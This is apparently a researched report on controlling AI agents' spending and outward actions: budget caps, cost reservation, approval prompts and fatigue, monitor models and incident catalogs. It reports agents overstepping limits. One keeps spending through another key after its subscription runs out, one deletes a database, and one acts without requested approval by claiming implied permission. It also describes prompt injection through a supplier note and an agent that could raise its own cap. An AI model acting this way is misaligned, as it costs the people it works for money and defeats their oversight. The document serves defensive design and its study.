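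What a spending limit does can change even at a single provider. In *OpenAI*, Willison welcomed a monthly cap for projects in 2024 because requests beyond it would fail. According to a later forum thread, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage*, the monthly budget only sent alerts. OpenAI's *Spend limits* now describes both alerts and hard limits, and a monthly limit blocks requests only if the customer also turns on "Enforce a hard limit". A customer who set a limit years ago should check what it does today.

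Automatic refills are safe when a spending limit caps their total. On Anthropic's Team plans, the owner sets a monthly limit when setting up refills. With $100 refills and a $300 limit, a runaway agent can cost about $300 in a month.

### Step limits

The simplest limit stops a run after a fixed number of steps. This eventually ends a loop, but it doesn't cap spending, because the cost of a step varies. In the earlier hundred-step example, reading cost $4.22 with stored copies and $87 without, and a limit of 100 steps would allow either. Renting a large server also counts as one step, the same as reading a line of text.

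Khan measured this gap in *Token Budgets* by running the LangGraph retry loop under several kinds of limit, with a target of $0.0054 per run. The step limits were typical settings for three agent frameworks. The table shows average spending over about ten runs, as a percentage of the target.

| Limit | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, recursion limit of 20 | 118% | 881% | 606% |
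| CrewAI, 5 iterations | 80% | 1,395% | No run finished |
| AutoGen, 4 turns | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| Dollar counter, checked after each call | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| LiteLLM gateway, checked after each call | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Cost reserved before each call | 12% | 0% | 34% |

CrewAI's five iterations cost less than half a cent on GPT-4o mini and about 7.5 cents on Claude Haiku 4.5, roughly 17 times as much. Llama wrote tool calls that the software couldn't read, and CrewAI stopped before reaching its step limit.

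The comparison is a little unfair, since step limits were not designed to enforce a dollar amount. Khan included them because developers use them for that purpose. A developer who does this should multiply the number of steps allowed by the price of the most expensive step, not the average one.

### Counting dollars after each call

A program can add up what its calls cost and stop when the total reaches the budget. It has to count dollars rather than tokens because, on Fable 5.2, writing a token costs 200 times as much as reading one from storage.

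Providers report how many tokens a call used only after the call ends, so the easiest method is to update the spending total then. This always lets one call exceed the budget. If an agent has spent $49.90 of a $50 budget and its next call costs $2, the total ends at $51.90.

Checking spending after each call is good enough for most companies, as long as single calls are small compared with the budget and agents don't share it. The overrun is usually less serious than Khan's table suggests. Spending there reached 168% of the budget, but the budget was only half a cent and the excess about a third of a cent. Checking after each call is risky where one call can be huge, like the two-million-token call in Khan's catalog.

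### Reserving the cost before each call

To avoid the excess call, the program has to set the money aside beforehand:

1. Estimate the highest possible cost of the call. This is the text to be read, at the reading price, plus the longest answer allowed, at the writing price.
2. Refuse the call if the estimate exceeds what is left of the budget.
3. Otherwise, subtract the estimate from the budget.
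4. Make the call.
5. Work out the actual cost from the provider's usage figures and add the difference back to the budget.

Suppose an agent on Fable 5.2 has a budget of $1 and a limit of 4,000 tokens per answer. An answer of that length would cost 16 cents. The agent's first call reads 30,000 tokens at full price, and each later call reads 2,500 more. The model writes only 500 tokens per call, which costs 2 cents.

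| Call | Budget before | Reserved | Actual cost | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $0.24 + $0.16 = $0.40 | $0.26 | $0.74 |
| 2 | $0.74 | $0.26 + $0.16 = $0.42 | $0.28 | $0.46 |
| 3 | $0.46 | $0.28 + $0.16 = $0.44 | $0.30 | $0.16 |
| 4 | $0.16 | $0.30 + $0.16 = $0.46 | Refused | $0.16 |

The agent stops after spending 84 cents on three calls. A program that checked spending only after each call would have allowed a fourth, bringing the total to $1.16.

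Khan's version of the reservation method never went over budget in 382 sessions with real models. In a separate test of Claude Sonnet 4 with a two-cent cap, the step limits and after-call checks each overshot in all 30 of their runs, and the reservation method overshot in none. Khan had switched off the models' randomness, so those 30 runs were almost identical and provide little more evidence than a single run. Better evidence comes from 160 runs with varying randomness, in which the method never overshot or refused a call it should have allowed.

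The runs that never overshot the cap include runs in which the agent did nothing. The 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in the first table means the estimate for the first call was already above the cap. The result also depends on how accurate the estimate is. When Khan used a rougher one in a Python simulation, the same method spent 168% of the cap on Claude and 153% on Llama.

### What a cautious estimate costs

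Khan's default method counts every byte of a request as a token, which greatly overestimates the number of tokens in ordinary English. For Anthropic's models, it also doubles the estimate as a safety margin, because requests with complicated tool descriptions had used up to 1.88 times the unadjusted estimate. The method therefore reserves 4 to 6 times the actual cost. Over 5,190 calls, the mean ratio was 6.2 and the median was 2.5, so a minority of calls with very high estimates accounts for much of the excess.

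The program reserves money before each call and returns any unused money afterward, but it can still refuse work that the budget would have covered. Khan gave an agent 40 small tasks and five cents. The agent completed 22 for 4.04 cents, and the program refused the other 18. The completed tasks cost an average of 0.18 cents each, so the remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for about five more. But the program was reserving 5.64 times the actual cost, or about one cent per task, slightly more than was left.

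A method that learns from earlier calls reduced the median reservation to 2.1 times the actual cost. Asking the provider to count the tokens first brings the reservation close to the actual cost, but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to every call, or about one and a half to three minutes over a hundred steps.

Discounts for stored text further widen the gap between what a program reserves and what it spends. Reading 200,000 stored tokens on Fable 5.2 costs 4 cents. If the stored copy has expired, storing them again costs $2, so a program that can't be sure the copy is still there has to reserve $2.

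Hidden reasoning is a more serious problem, because it can make the estimate too low. According to Khan, some providers bill for reasoning text that the maximum answer length doesn't cover. If the model in the $1 example wrote 20,000 hidden tokens on its first call, they would add 80 cents and bring the cost of that call to $1.06. Khan recommends limiting reasoning with the provider's setting and adding that limit to each reservation.

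The method also relies on the provider to report usage correctly. Khan cites four reports from users of Pydantic AI, another agent framework, where the figures were missing or wrong. In a simulation where the provider reported half the true cost, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over budget, by 14% on average across all of them. When the provider reported a fifth of the true cost, every session went over, by an average of 138%. Correcting the total against the real bill after every three calls cut that average to 23%, but AWS and Google Cloud can take a day to publish actual costs, so few companies could correct it that often.

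### Agents that share a budget

Reserving money works only if no other agent can spend it in the meantime. Khan tested this with three agents sharing a budget of 60 thousandths of a cent. The program estimated that each agent's call would cost 31 thousandths, but each cost 23.

In all 30 runs of the faulty version, the three agents checked the balance before any of them had recorded a cost, and together they spent 69 thousandths.

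The usual fix is a lock, which makes the other agents wait while one checks the balance and reserves its money. With the lock, the first agent reserved 31 thousandths, which left 29, so the program refused the other two. None of the 30 runs with the lock went over budget. However, the first agent spent only 23 thousandths, and the budget would have covered two calls. If a refused agent had tried again after the first one's refund, 37 thousandths would have been available, enough for it to go ahead.

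Dividing the budget among the agents beforehand also works if each share is large enough. When three agents split 60 thousandths, each got 20 and couldn't start. When they split 100, each got 33 and all three finished within the budget.

The three agents overspent by a tiny amount, but the excess grows with the number of agents. If a thousand subagents find $1 left in a shared budget and each makes a 26-cent call, they spend $260.

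Khan's library is written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects programs that let two agents use the same budget without a lock. That helps developers who forget the lock, but most frameworks in the catalog are written in Python, where developers have to remember it. Four lines of Python did just as well as the library for a single agent. Neither a lock nor the library works for agents on different machines, which need a shared counter outside any one program.

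### A gateway for all model calls

A gateway can keep that shared counter. It is a program that relays every call between a company's agents and the model providers.

Zuplo (2026) sells a gateway that checks each request against limits for the app, the team and the whole gateway, and refuses the request if any limit has been exceeded. The person who runs an app can't switch off the team's limit. The gateway can also send over-budget requests to a cheaper model instead of refusing them. This lets useful work continue, but it also lets an agent stuck in a loop keep running at a lower price.

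Anthropic offers a gateway for companies whose developers use Claude. *Claude apps gateway spend limits* explains that an administrator can cap each developer's spending by day, week or month. The gateway refuses requests only after a developer has passed the cap, so one request can take spending over it. The gateway tracks spending using its own cost estimates, which may differ from the provider's bill.

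According to Goldstuck, AWS chief executive Matt Garman said that AWS's Bedrock Gateway enforces its dollar budgets before a request reaches the model. This blocks a request that would exceed the budget only if the gateway also reserves the cost of that request. If it only compares past spending with the budget, the request still goes through.

AWS also lets customers set gateway limits on requests, tokens per minute and simultaneous connections. These slow a loop down, which gives people more time to notice it, but they don't limit total spending. An agent that makes one 26-cent call a minute spends more than $11,000 in 30 days.

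A gateway also misses whatever doesn't pass through it, such as rented servers, purchases and calls made directly to a provider with another key.

### Limits in the provider's account

A spending limit set in the model provider's account covers every call billed to that account or project, whichever program makes it. So it would also have covered the application that Google AI Studio's agent wrote, which kept calling Gemini after the agent had finished.

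OpenAI lets customers set monthly spending limits for the whole organisation and for single projects, but enforcement isn't instant, so spending can slightly exceed a limit. Google's project spending caps for the Gemini API have a delay of about ten minutes, and customers pay for whatever they spend in that time, according to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*. In ten minutes, an agent stuck in a loop at $20 an hour would spend $3.33, while one spending at the accounting agent's pace would spend over $8,300.

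Providers also set their own caps. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists monthly maximums of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three standard tiers, and none for customers with custom terms. Google had similar caps in April, ranging from $250 for new paying customers to $100,000 or more.

Anthropic's speed limits determine how quickly an agent could reach the monthly spending maximum. A customer on the lowest standard tier can have Fable 5.2 read 500,000 new tokens and write 100,000 every minute. That comes to $8 a minute at ordinary prices, so an agent running at full speed would reach the $500 maximum in about an hour. On the highest tier, an agent could spend $64 a minute and would reach the $200,000 maximum in just over two days. The provider's cap protects a small customer fairly well, but a large customer needs to set its own lower limit.

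Customers can set such limits for the organisation or for a workspace, which is a division of the account. Anthropic warns that a limit on the default workspace may not cover some usage, including sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts. The organisation's limit covers those sessions.

When a customer reaches the monthly spending limit for their tier, Anthropic returns the same type of error as when the customer sends requests too fast. An agent may mistake this for a brief delay and keep retrying, without success, until the next month.

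Caps can also block work before spending reaches the limit. In September 2026, a user reported in *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026) that Gemini had refused requests for about 15 hours, although spending was at ¥9,089, less than half the cap. The post doesn't establish the cause.

### Limits in the cloud account

Of these places, only the cloud account can have a limit that covers rented servers as well as models. Limits there have mostly been the slowest to take effect, because AWS Budgets and the actions it triggers rely on late billing data.

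Customers can build faster limits themselves. *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock*, a guide on the company's help site, AWS re:Post, describes two ways to limit spending on model use. One uses exact billing data, costs about $3.50 a month to run and reacts about an hour late. The other reads the log of model calls, reacts almost at once and costs about $15.50 a month. If a loop costs $20 an hour, the faster version would pay for itself the first time it stopped one.

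Google Cloud introduced spending caps in July 2026, according to *Google Cloud adds AI spend caps & early anomaly alerts* (Mitchell, 2026). Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that each cap covers one service in one project and uses costs estimated at list prices. These estimates are available sooner than the bill. When the estimated cost reaches the cap, Google blocks new requests but completes those already running, and the customer pays for any excess.

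The spending caps cover Google's AI services and two services for running small programs. They don't cover ordinary rented servers, so they wouldn't have stopped an agent like the one that scanned DN42. If somebody lifts a cap to let urgent work finish, the cap stays off for the rest of the month unless they raise the amount.

For servers, a rule about what an agent may rent works better than a limit on the bill. InfoQ recommends giving each agent its own AWS account, with a rule that refuses expensive types of server. AWS applies the rule when the agent makes the request, a day before the cost appears. The rule doesn't limit total spending, though, so an agent could still start a hundred small servers.

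| Where the customer sets the limit | What it covers | What can still cost money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI account | A month's use by an organisation or project | A small overrun |
| Anthropic account | A month's use by an organisation or workspace | Some use of the default workspace, if only that has a limit |
| Google AI Studio | A month's Gemini use by a project | About ten minutes of use |
| Google Cloud account | A month's use of one service in one project | Requests already running, and other services |
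| Bedrock Gateway at AWS | Model use by a user, group or application | Servers, and calls outside the gateway |

### Every credential needs a cap

The most a company can lose is the sum of the caps on all the credentials its agents can use. If any of them has no cap, there is no maximum. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a user reports that a coding agent used up its subscription, then kept working through a separately billed key and spent about $453 in a day.

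A subscription that runs out limits spending only if the agent has no other way to pay. Before an overnight run, the company can list every key, card and cloud login the agent can reach, including those in other programs' settings files. It should remove the ones the agent doesn't need and cap spending on the rest. Giving each agent a separate key makes it easier to tell from the bill which one spent the money.

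The administrator's key needs the most protection because it can be used to change spending limits. Anthropic's *Set Spend Limit* describes how a program can make these changes, so an agent that held the key could raise its own limit.

### When the cap stops work halfway

Suppose the invoice agent reaches its cap after sending 120 of 300 reminders. No error has occurred, but 180 customers haven't received a reminder. If the next run starts without a record of the first, it may also send the first 120 customers a second one.

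The firm could avoid this by having the software save each customer's name as soon as the reminder goes out. The software could also stop moving on to new customers once it has used 80% of the budget, and use the rest to finish the current one and write a report. Agent frameworks don't always help with this. Khan notes that a maintainer of OpenAI's toolkit, when asked what happens when a run hits the step limit, admitted, "We don't have anything amazing here right now."

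A cap on the whole account stops even more. OpenAI warns that hard limits can interrupt live services. If the invoice agent shares a project with the website's customer service assistant and reaches the limit because it is stuck in a loop, the assistant goes offline too until somebody raises the limit or the month ends. Separate projects with separate limits prevent this. An alert at half the limit gives someone time to find out whether the agent is stuck or just busy.

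### Rules at Uber and Ramp

Some companies now limit what each employee can spend. Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then introduced a cap, according to ITPro's *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls*. The cap is $1,500 worth of tokens a month for each coding tool, Mint reports, so an employee who uses two tools can spend $3,000.

An agent spending $20 an hour would reach the employee's $1,500 monthly limit in 75 hours, and one spending at the accounting agent's pace would reach it in less than two minutes. Either way, the company loses $1,500 instead of $50,000, but the employee has no allowance left for the rest of the month. A daily limit of $75 would cut the loss to $75 and still allow $1,500 over 20 working days, but it would restrict employees who do most of their coding in a few busy days.

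The right spending limit depends heavily on the company. Ramp, which provides corporate credit cards, found that the 1% of its clients with the highest AI spending per employee paid about $7,450 per person a month, while the median client paid $11. A $1,500 cap would let the median client spend 136 times its normal amount.

Ramp restricts its own staff's use of AI models by type of task. IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* quotes Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, on a rule against using frontier models, the most capable and expensive ones, for certain tasks that repeat overnight, such as a daily news briefing. A ten-step run like the earlier example costs $1.52 at full price on Fable 5.2. If a thousand employees each scheduled one every night, the company would pay about $555,000 a year. No single run would look unusual, so a limit on each run wouldn't prevent the expense.

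Domino Data Lab, a software company, previously had no spending limits, and some employees ran up very large bills. It now gives each person a monthly token budget based on how much value it expects from their work. It has also added what its security chief, Chris Talevi, calls a self-approval mechanism. If this lets employees raise their own budgets, the limit only pauses work until someone approves more spending. That would stop an agent looping overnight, provided the agent can't approve the increase itself.

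## Approval, drafts and narrow permissions for outward actions

A monthly cap of $600 would not have stopped the invoice agent's reminder to the joinery, because that step cost only 11 cents. To prevent such a mistake, the firm has to restrict what the agent can send, publish, pay or change, regardless of cost.

### Seven controls and what each one stops

Approving actions one at a time stops only the mistakes the approver can recognise. The joinery's reminder looks correct to anyone who doesn't know about the bank transfer, so the approver also needs to see the unmatched payment.

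In draft-only mode, an agent can write emails but not send them. For example, it might save a reminder draft for each customer with an overdue invoice, and someone in accounts would edit and send the drafts after the run ends. The agent may not know which drafts were sent, so next week's run could add a second draft for the same customer.

Delayed sending holds each email for a set time, such as an hour, then sends it unless somebody cancels it. If the agent writes six emails a minute, about 360 are waiting at any time, and the firm can delete them all after spotting one bad one. The delay only prevents mistakes if somebody checks the queue.

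A list of permitted recipients stops emails to strangers and to addresses the agent has guessed, but it doesn't check what the emails contain. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only the totals of some supplier invoices. The agent copies the individual invoice lines into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but the file contains details the auditor isn't meant to receive. In this example, instructions planted in a supplier's note mislead the agent, though an agent could also attach the wrong file by mistake.

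A volume limit, like the 50 emails a day in the sales campaign, restricts how many mistakes an agent can make in a day but doesn't prevent the first one. Payments need both a limit on the size of each payment and a limit on the daily total, much like the checks brokers run on orders.

Separate credentials for testing and live systems keep an agent's experiments away from customers. The agent gets a login to a test copy, and only a person holds the login to the live system. Wang and colleagues recommend this for anyone building agents. Separate credentials would have prevented a deletion like Replit's, but they would not stop a person from installing a faulty change that had worked on the copy.

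Finally, someone can review a sample of the agent's work afterwards. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) lists such auditing as one of three key ways to oversee agents, along with real-time monitoring and steering. Auditing comes too late to stop the faulty emails it uncovers, but it can prevent more from going out. If 3% of emails are faulty, a person who reads 20 a week at random has a 46% chance of seeing a faulty one in the first week and a 91% chance within four weeks.

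### Instructions and software

A company can set up any of these controls in software or merely ask the model to follow them.

| Control | Enforced by software | Only an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The mail tool holds the email until a person clicks | "Ask me before you send" |
| Drafts only | The agent has no tool that sends | "Only write drafts" |
| Delay | The mail system keeps the email for an hour | "Wait an hour before sending" |
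| Permitted recipients | The mail tool refuses other addresses | "Only write to customers" |
| Volume limit | A counter outside the agent refuses the 51st email | "Send at most 50 a day" |
| Separate credentials | The agent's login doesn't open the live database | "Don't touch the live database" |
| Samples | A program picks emails at random for a reviewer | The agent chooses examples for its report |

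It makes sense to tell the agent the limit as well as enforce it in software, because an agent that knows the limit wastes fewer steps on calls the software will refuse. The software also has to cover every route to an action. An agent with no email tool can still send email if it controls a browser that is logged in to the mailbox.

Some products use a second model to review each action. Software blocks any action that model rejects, but the model can be wrong. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions for agents. Twelve enforced the user's rules through ordinary program code or by asking the user. Others relied on a model's judgment at some point.

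### Choosing by stakes and reversibility

If a person had to approve everything, the firm would save little work by using an agent. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published in September 2025, offers a way to decide where control matters most. The organisation brings together AI companies, academics and civil society groups. Its framework has three factors:

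- stakes, meaning how serious the consequences of a failure could be
- reversibility, meaning how easily someone can correct or undo the action
- affordances, meaning what the agent's design lets it do, such as remembering earlier sessions or choosing and combining tools freely

The framework is about how closely automated systems should monitor an agent, but its first two factors also give a workable rule for choosing controls.

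| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can undo it | Let the agent act and review samples | Let the agent act on a copy or within tight limits, and check the result the same day |
| Nobody can undo it | Restrict recipients and volume, and approve in batches | Have a person approve the exact action |

If the agent has a long memory and can choose its tools freely, the firm should lean towards the stricter option, because the agent's errors are harder to foresee.

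Partnership on AI classes sending a message, starting a payment, and deleting or overwriting data as irreversible. It gives website text as an example of low stakes. Applied to the invoice firm, the rule might work out like this:

| Action | Stakes | Can the firm undo it? | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment reminder to a customer | Usually low | No | List of customers, daily limit, one batch to approve each morning |
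| Blog post | Low for general advice, high if it names someone or makes a promise | Only partly | Drafts only, and a person publishes |
| Refund of $4,200 | High | Only if the recipient cooperates | A person approves the amount and the recipient |
| Change to the customer database | High | Only from a recent backup that works | The agent changes a copy, and a person applies the change to the live system |

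The type of action is only a rough first indication of how much is at stake. The attack on the matplotlib maintainer was website text too, and a reminder to a customer who is about to sign a large contract is riskier than most reminders. Refunds vary even more, so the firm could let the agent issue refunds of up to $50 each without approval, to a total of $500 a day, and have it ask about anything larger.

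A company can also make some actions easier to undo. A tested backup lets it reverse a database change, and a one-hour sending delay gives it time to cancel an email. Either may be cheaper than having a person approve every action for years.

### How the controls did in rebuilt incidents

Wang and colleagues reran about half of their ROGUE-AI replications with defences taken from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes. In one type, a simulated user had to confirm actions and approved only those requested in the task. The table shows how many sessions ended in harm.

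| Model | Simulated user confirms | Software tracks where data came from | Software checks, such as permitted lists, narrow credentials and caps | Instructions or labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 3 of 144 | 0 of 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0 of 27 | 0 of 33 | 6 of 154 | 3 of 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 7 of 144 | 2 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 5 of 144 | 11 of 39 |
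| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 5 of 144 | 10 of 39 |

With software checks, harm still occurred in 2% to 5% of sessions. Instructions worked about as well for three of the models, but harm still occurred in more than a quarter of sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. How well instructions work therefore depends on the model, and a company that relies on them may have to retest them whenever it changes models. The results for instructions, in the last column, also reflect labels that mark untrusted text and a model that monitors the agent's actions.

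The result for confirmation is encouraging but easy to overrate. For a single model, 27 sessions without harm are compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 12%. The simulated user also never got tired and always knew what the task required, advantages a real approver may lack. However, it approved whatever the task asked for, so it would presumably have let through the joinery's reminder, which a real approver might have stopped.

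Confirmation can also keep an agent from finishing the user's task. GPT-5.6-luna finished the task in 7 of 27 sessions with confirmation (26%), compared with 94 of 234 without any defence (40%). Wang and colleagues think the agent probably stopped to wait for an answer, or the user refused a step that the task needed. The other four models finished a larger share of tasks with confirmation; Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, finished 78% instead of 66%. The sessions with and without confirmation came from different mixes of incidents, so neither the drop nor the gains can be attributed to confirmation alone.

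### People who approve without reading

After enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve and may click "allow" without reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts (requests to allow a single action). Most of these prompts are probably for harmless commands that a careful reader would approve too, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

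In an experiment described in the same article, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

People did much better in the study by Hossain and colleagues, where those who saw an ordinary prompt refused 45% of unsafe requests. But they made only 12 decisions each, half of the requests were unsafe, and reviewing was their only task. Someone in accounts who approves reminders between phone calls, when nearly all the reminders are correct, is in a position more like that of Anthropic's testers.

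According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect. For instance, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains.

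*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, not growing trust. Vendors can easily mistake a hundred approvals in a row for trust, but they are a poor reason for a product to stop requiring approval.

Experienced users still supervise their agents, though. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting is a reasonable way to supervise coding, because a programmer can usually undo the last few changes, but it comes too late once an email has been sent.

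### Better prompts and fewer of them

Hossain and colleagues also tested whether a better prompt helps. They divided 80 volunteers into four equal groups and showed each group a different kind of prompt.

| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
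| The details, the user's original rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the facts better may have helped further, but the groups were so small that this difference could be chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and that prompt took twice as long to read as the worst one.

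People can spend that long on each decision if fewer actions need approval. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls would make about eight irreversible ones. Approving all 1,000 at 16 seconds each would take about four and a half hours, while approving only those eight would take less than five minutes, even at 33 seconds each. Limiting approval to irreversible actions is easy for a tool that only sends email, but much harder for a command line, which can both list files and delete them.

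An "always allow" button also reduces prompts, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that it quietly widens what the agent can do without asking. If someone in accounts clicks it to approve a reminder to one customer, the agent may also be able to email the firm's bank without approval. A permission that names the tool, the recipients and an end date is safer.

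### Approving in batches

Most messages the invoice agent sends are irreversible, so asking for approval only for those would still mean 300 prompts for 300 customers. The agent could instead draft all its reminders and present them in one list, with the customer, the amount and any unmatched payment on each line. The reviewer would then see the joinery's $4,200 reminder next to an unmatched payment of $4,200.

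Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of single requests. Part of the gap is probably because people have opinions about plans, whereas a single command is usually fine. Approving a plan is also different from approving a batch. "Remind everyone who is over 30 days late" is a good plan, but the joinery's reminder still follows from it.

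The timing of approval matters as well. In a study by Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), *When Should Users Check?*, 48 people supervised agents and corrected their mistakes, confirming the work either at several points chosen by a model of the time involved or only at the end. Tasks took 13.54% less time with the intermediate points, and 81% of the participants preferred them. One participant in an earlier part of the study said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself". Outward actions need a confirmation just before the agent sends or pays, even if that isn't the most efficient point.

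### Automatic screening

Anthropic's main answer to approval fatigue is Auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions instead of the user, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The second model is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval.

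This check blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers. It caught 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only 6 that it had missed, so requiring both would have raised the total to just 943.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in Auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users choose their mode and people who approve by hand may be doing riskier work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since agents that stop less often get more work done.

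All of this concerns coding, where a dangerous command often looks dangerous. A check of this kind would probably have let through a polite reminder to a real customer about a real invoice, because it looks harmless. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Screening can work without a second model. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data went into each file and compares a planned action with the user's rule. In tests with planted instructions, one agent carried out forbidden actions in 52 of 120 runs without the monitor and 6 of 120 with it. The agent completed 104 of 120 harmless tasks without the monitor and 100 with it. The monitor needs a rule it can check and a full record of the agent's steps, which many office systems don't provide.

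Cursor combines several of these methods in its code editor. It handles many actions with lists of permitted commands and a sandbox, a closed-off area where commands can do little damage. A model reviews only the small share that remains.

### What products do by default

In August 2026, Anthropic let Claude send, reply to and forward email in Gmail. Before that, Claude could help manage an inbox but not send email, according to 9to5Google's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*. Acting without approval was optional, since Anthropic's help page at first stated that Claude would ask before each of these actions by default. On business plans, the account's owners decide whether members may turn off these approval requests.

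TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* reported that users were divided over Claude's email-sending feature. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* listed it only as a hazard because nobody had reported actual harm.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that Auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. According to the current version of Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude asks before sending each email outside Auto mode, but in Auto mode it can send one without asking unless an automatic check flags the email or the organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns there that the check can miss risky actions. Asked to "reply to the joinery", Claude might therefore have waited for approval in September but sent the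 email without it in November.

Users who want to review each email before it is sent can switch to manual approval or, where the option exists, set the sending tool to "Always ask". For the browser version, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* advises people to watch closely or consider manual approval when money, important files or messages in their name are involved. It also lists actions that Claude may not take in any mode, including purchases and permanent deletions.

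One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses Auto mode for all his coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he reads each review before it goes out.

A permission setting may not do what its name suggests. When Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, Claude had a setting called "Needs approval", but it once created an email draft without requesting approval. Its explanation was that the request had implied permission. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode requested approval before every action that a permission covered, but its agent mode, which controlled a remote browser, opened Gmail without doing so. These products change quickly, so a firm should test its own settings by having the agent email a colleague and checking whether it requests approval before sending.

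## How often this happens and what the records can show

Reading an agent's emails before they go out takes staff time, so a firm deciding how many to read would like to know how often agents do damage. Nobody has that figure. Several organisations list failures, but they disagree about what to list, and none of them knows how many agent runs went well.

### What counts as one incident

Before rebuilding anything for ROGUE-AI, Wang and colleagues cataloged 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 records from 2022 to early September 2026, including security flaws that nobody has exploited. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that covers every kind of AI, including self-driving cars and facial recognition. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards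 Monitor* explains its method.

| | ROGUE-AI's catalog | Agent Incident Registry | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry | An agent's action through a tool that did harm or achieved an attacker's goal | A disclosed event, attack campaign or security flaw | News reports of one event in which AI did harm or plausibly could |
| Who checks it | AI agents compare the report with the most detailed source they can open | One person labels it from a source and a quotation, and another reviews it | Language models classify the news, and the OECD doesn't verify it |
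| What it leaves out | Events on research prototypes | Deepfakes, biased output, disputes over training data | Whatever the news outlets it follows don't report |

The agents that checked the 253 incidents in ROGUE-AI confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or a model's name. They couldn't confirm 7, and the sources contradicted 2. According to a headline about one of those two, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Of the 244 verified incidents, 199 were eligible for rebuilding, mainly because an action the agent chose had caused the harm. Only 29 of those 199 rest on news reports alone.

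A quotation in the registry proves that a source made a claim, not that the claim is true. The second reviewer could see the first person's labels, so the review could catch mistakes but couldn't measure whether two people working separately would have labelled the records alike. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

The OECD's monitor is the least reliable of the three for counting. If an article appears more than four days after an event, the monitor is likely to count the article as a separate event. The OECD's description gives the number of new incidents and hazards as around 10 a day in one passage and 30 in another.

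The registry's 92 failures without an attacker are largely different in kind from ROGUE-AI's 90, though the totals are close. In the registry, 44 of the 92 involve physical machines that don't run on generative AI, and in another 10 the AI didn't take the action itself, which leaves 38. In ROGUE-AI, 62 of the 90 did harm in real use, and nearly all the others happened in AI companies' own tests.

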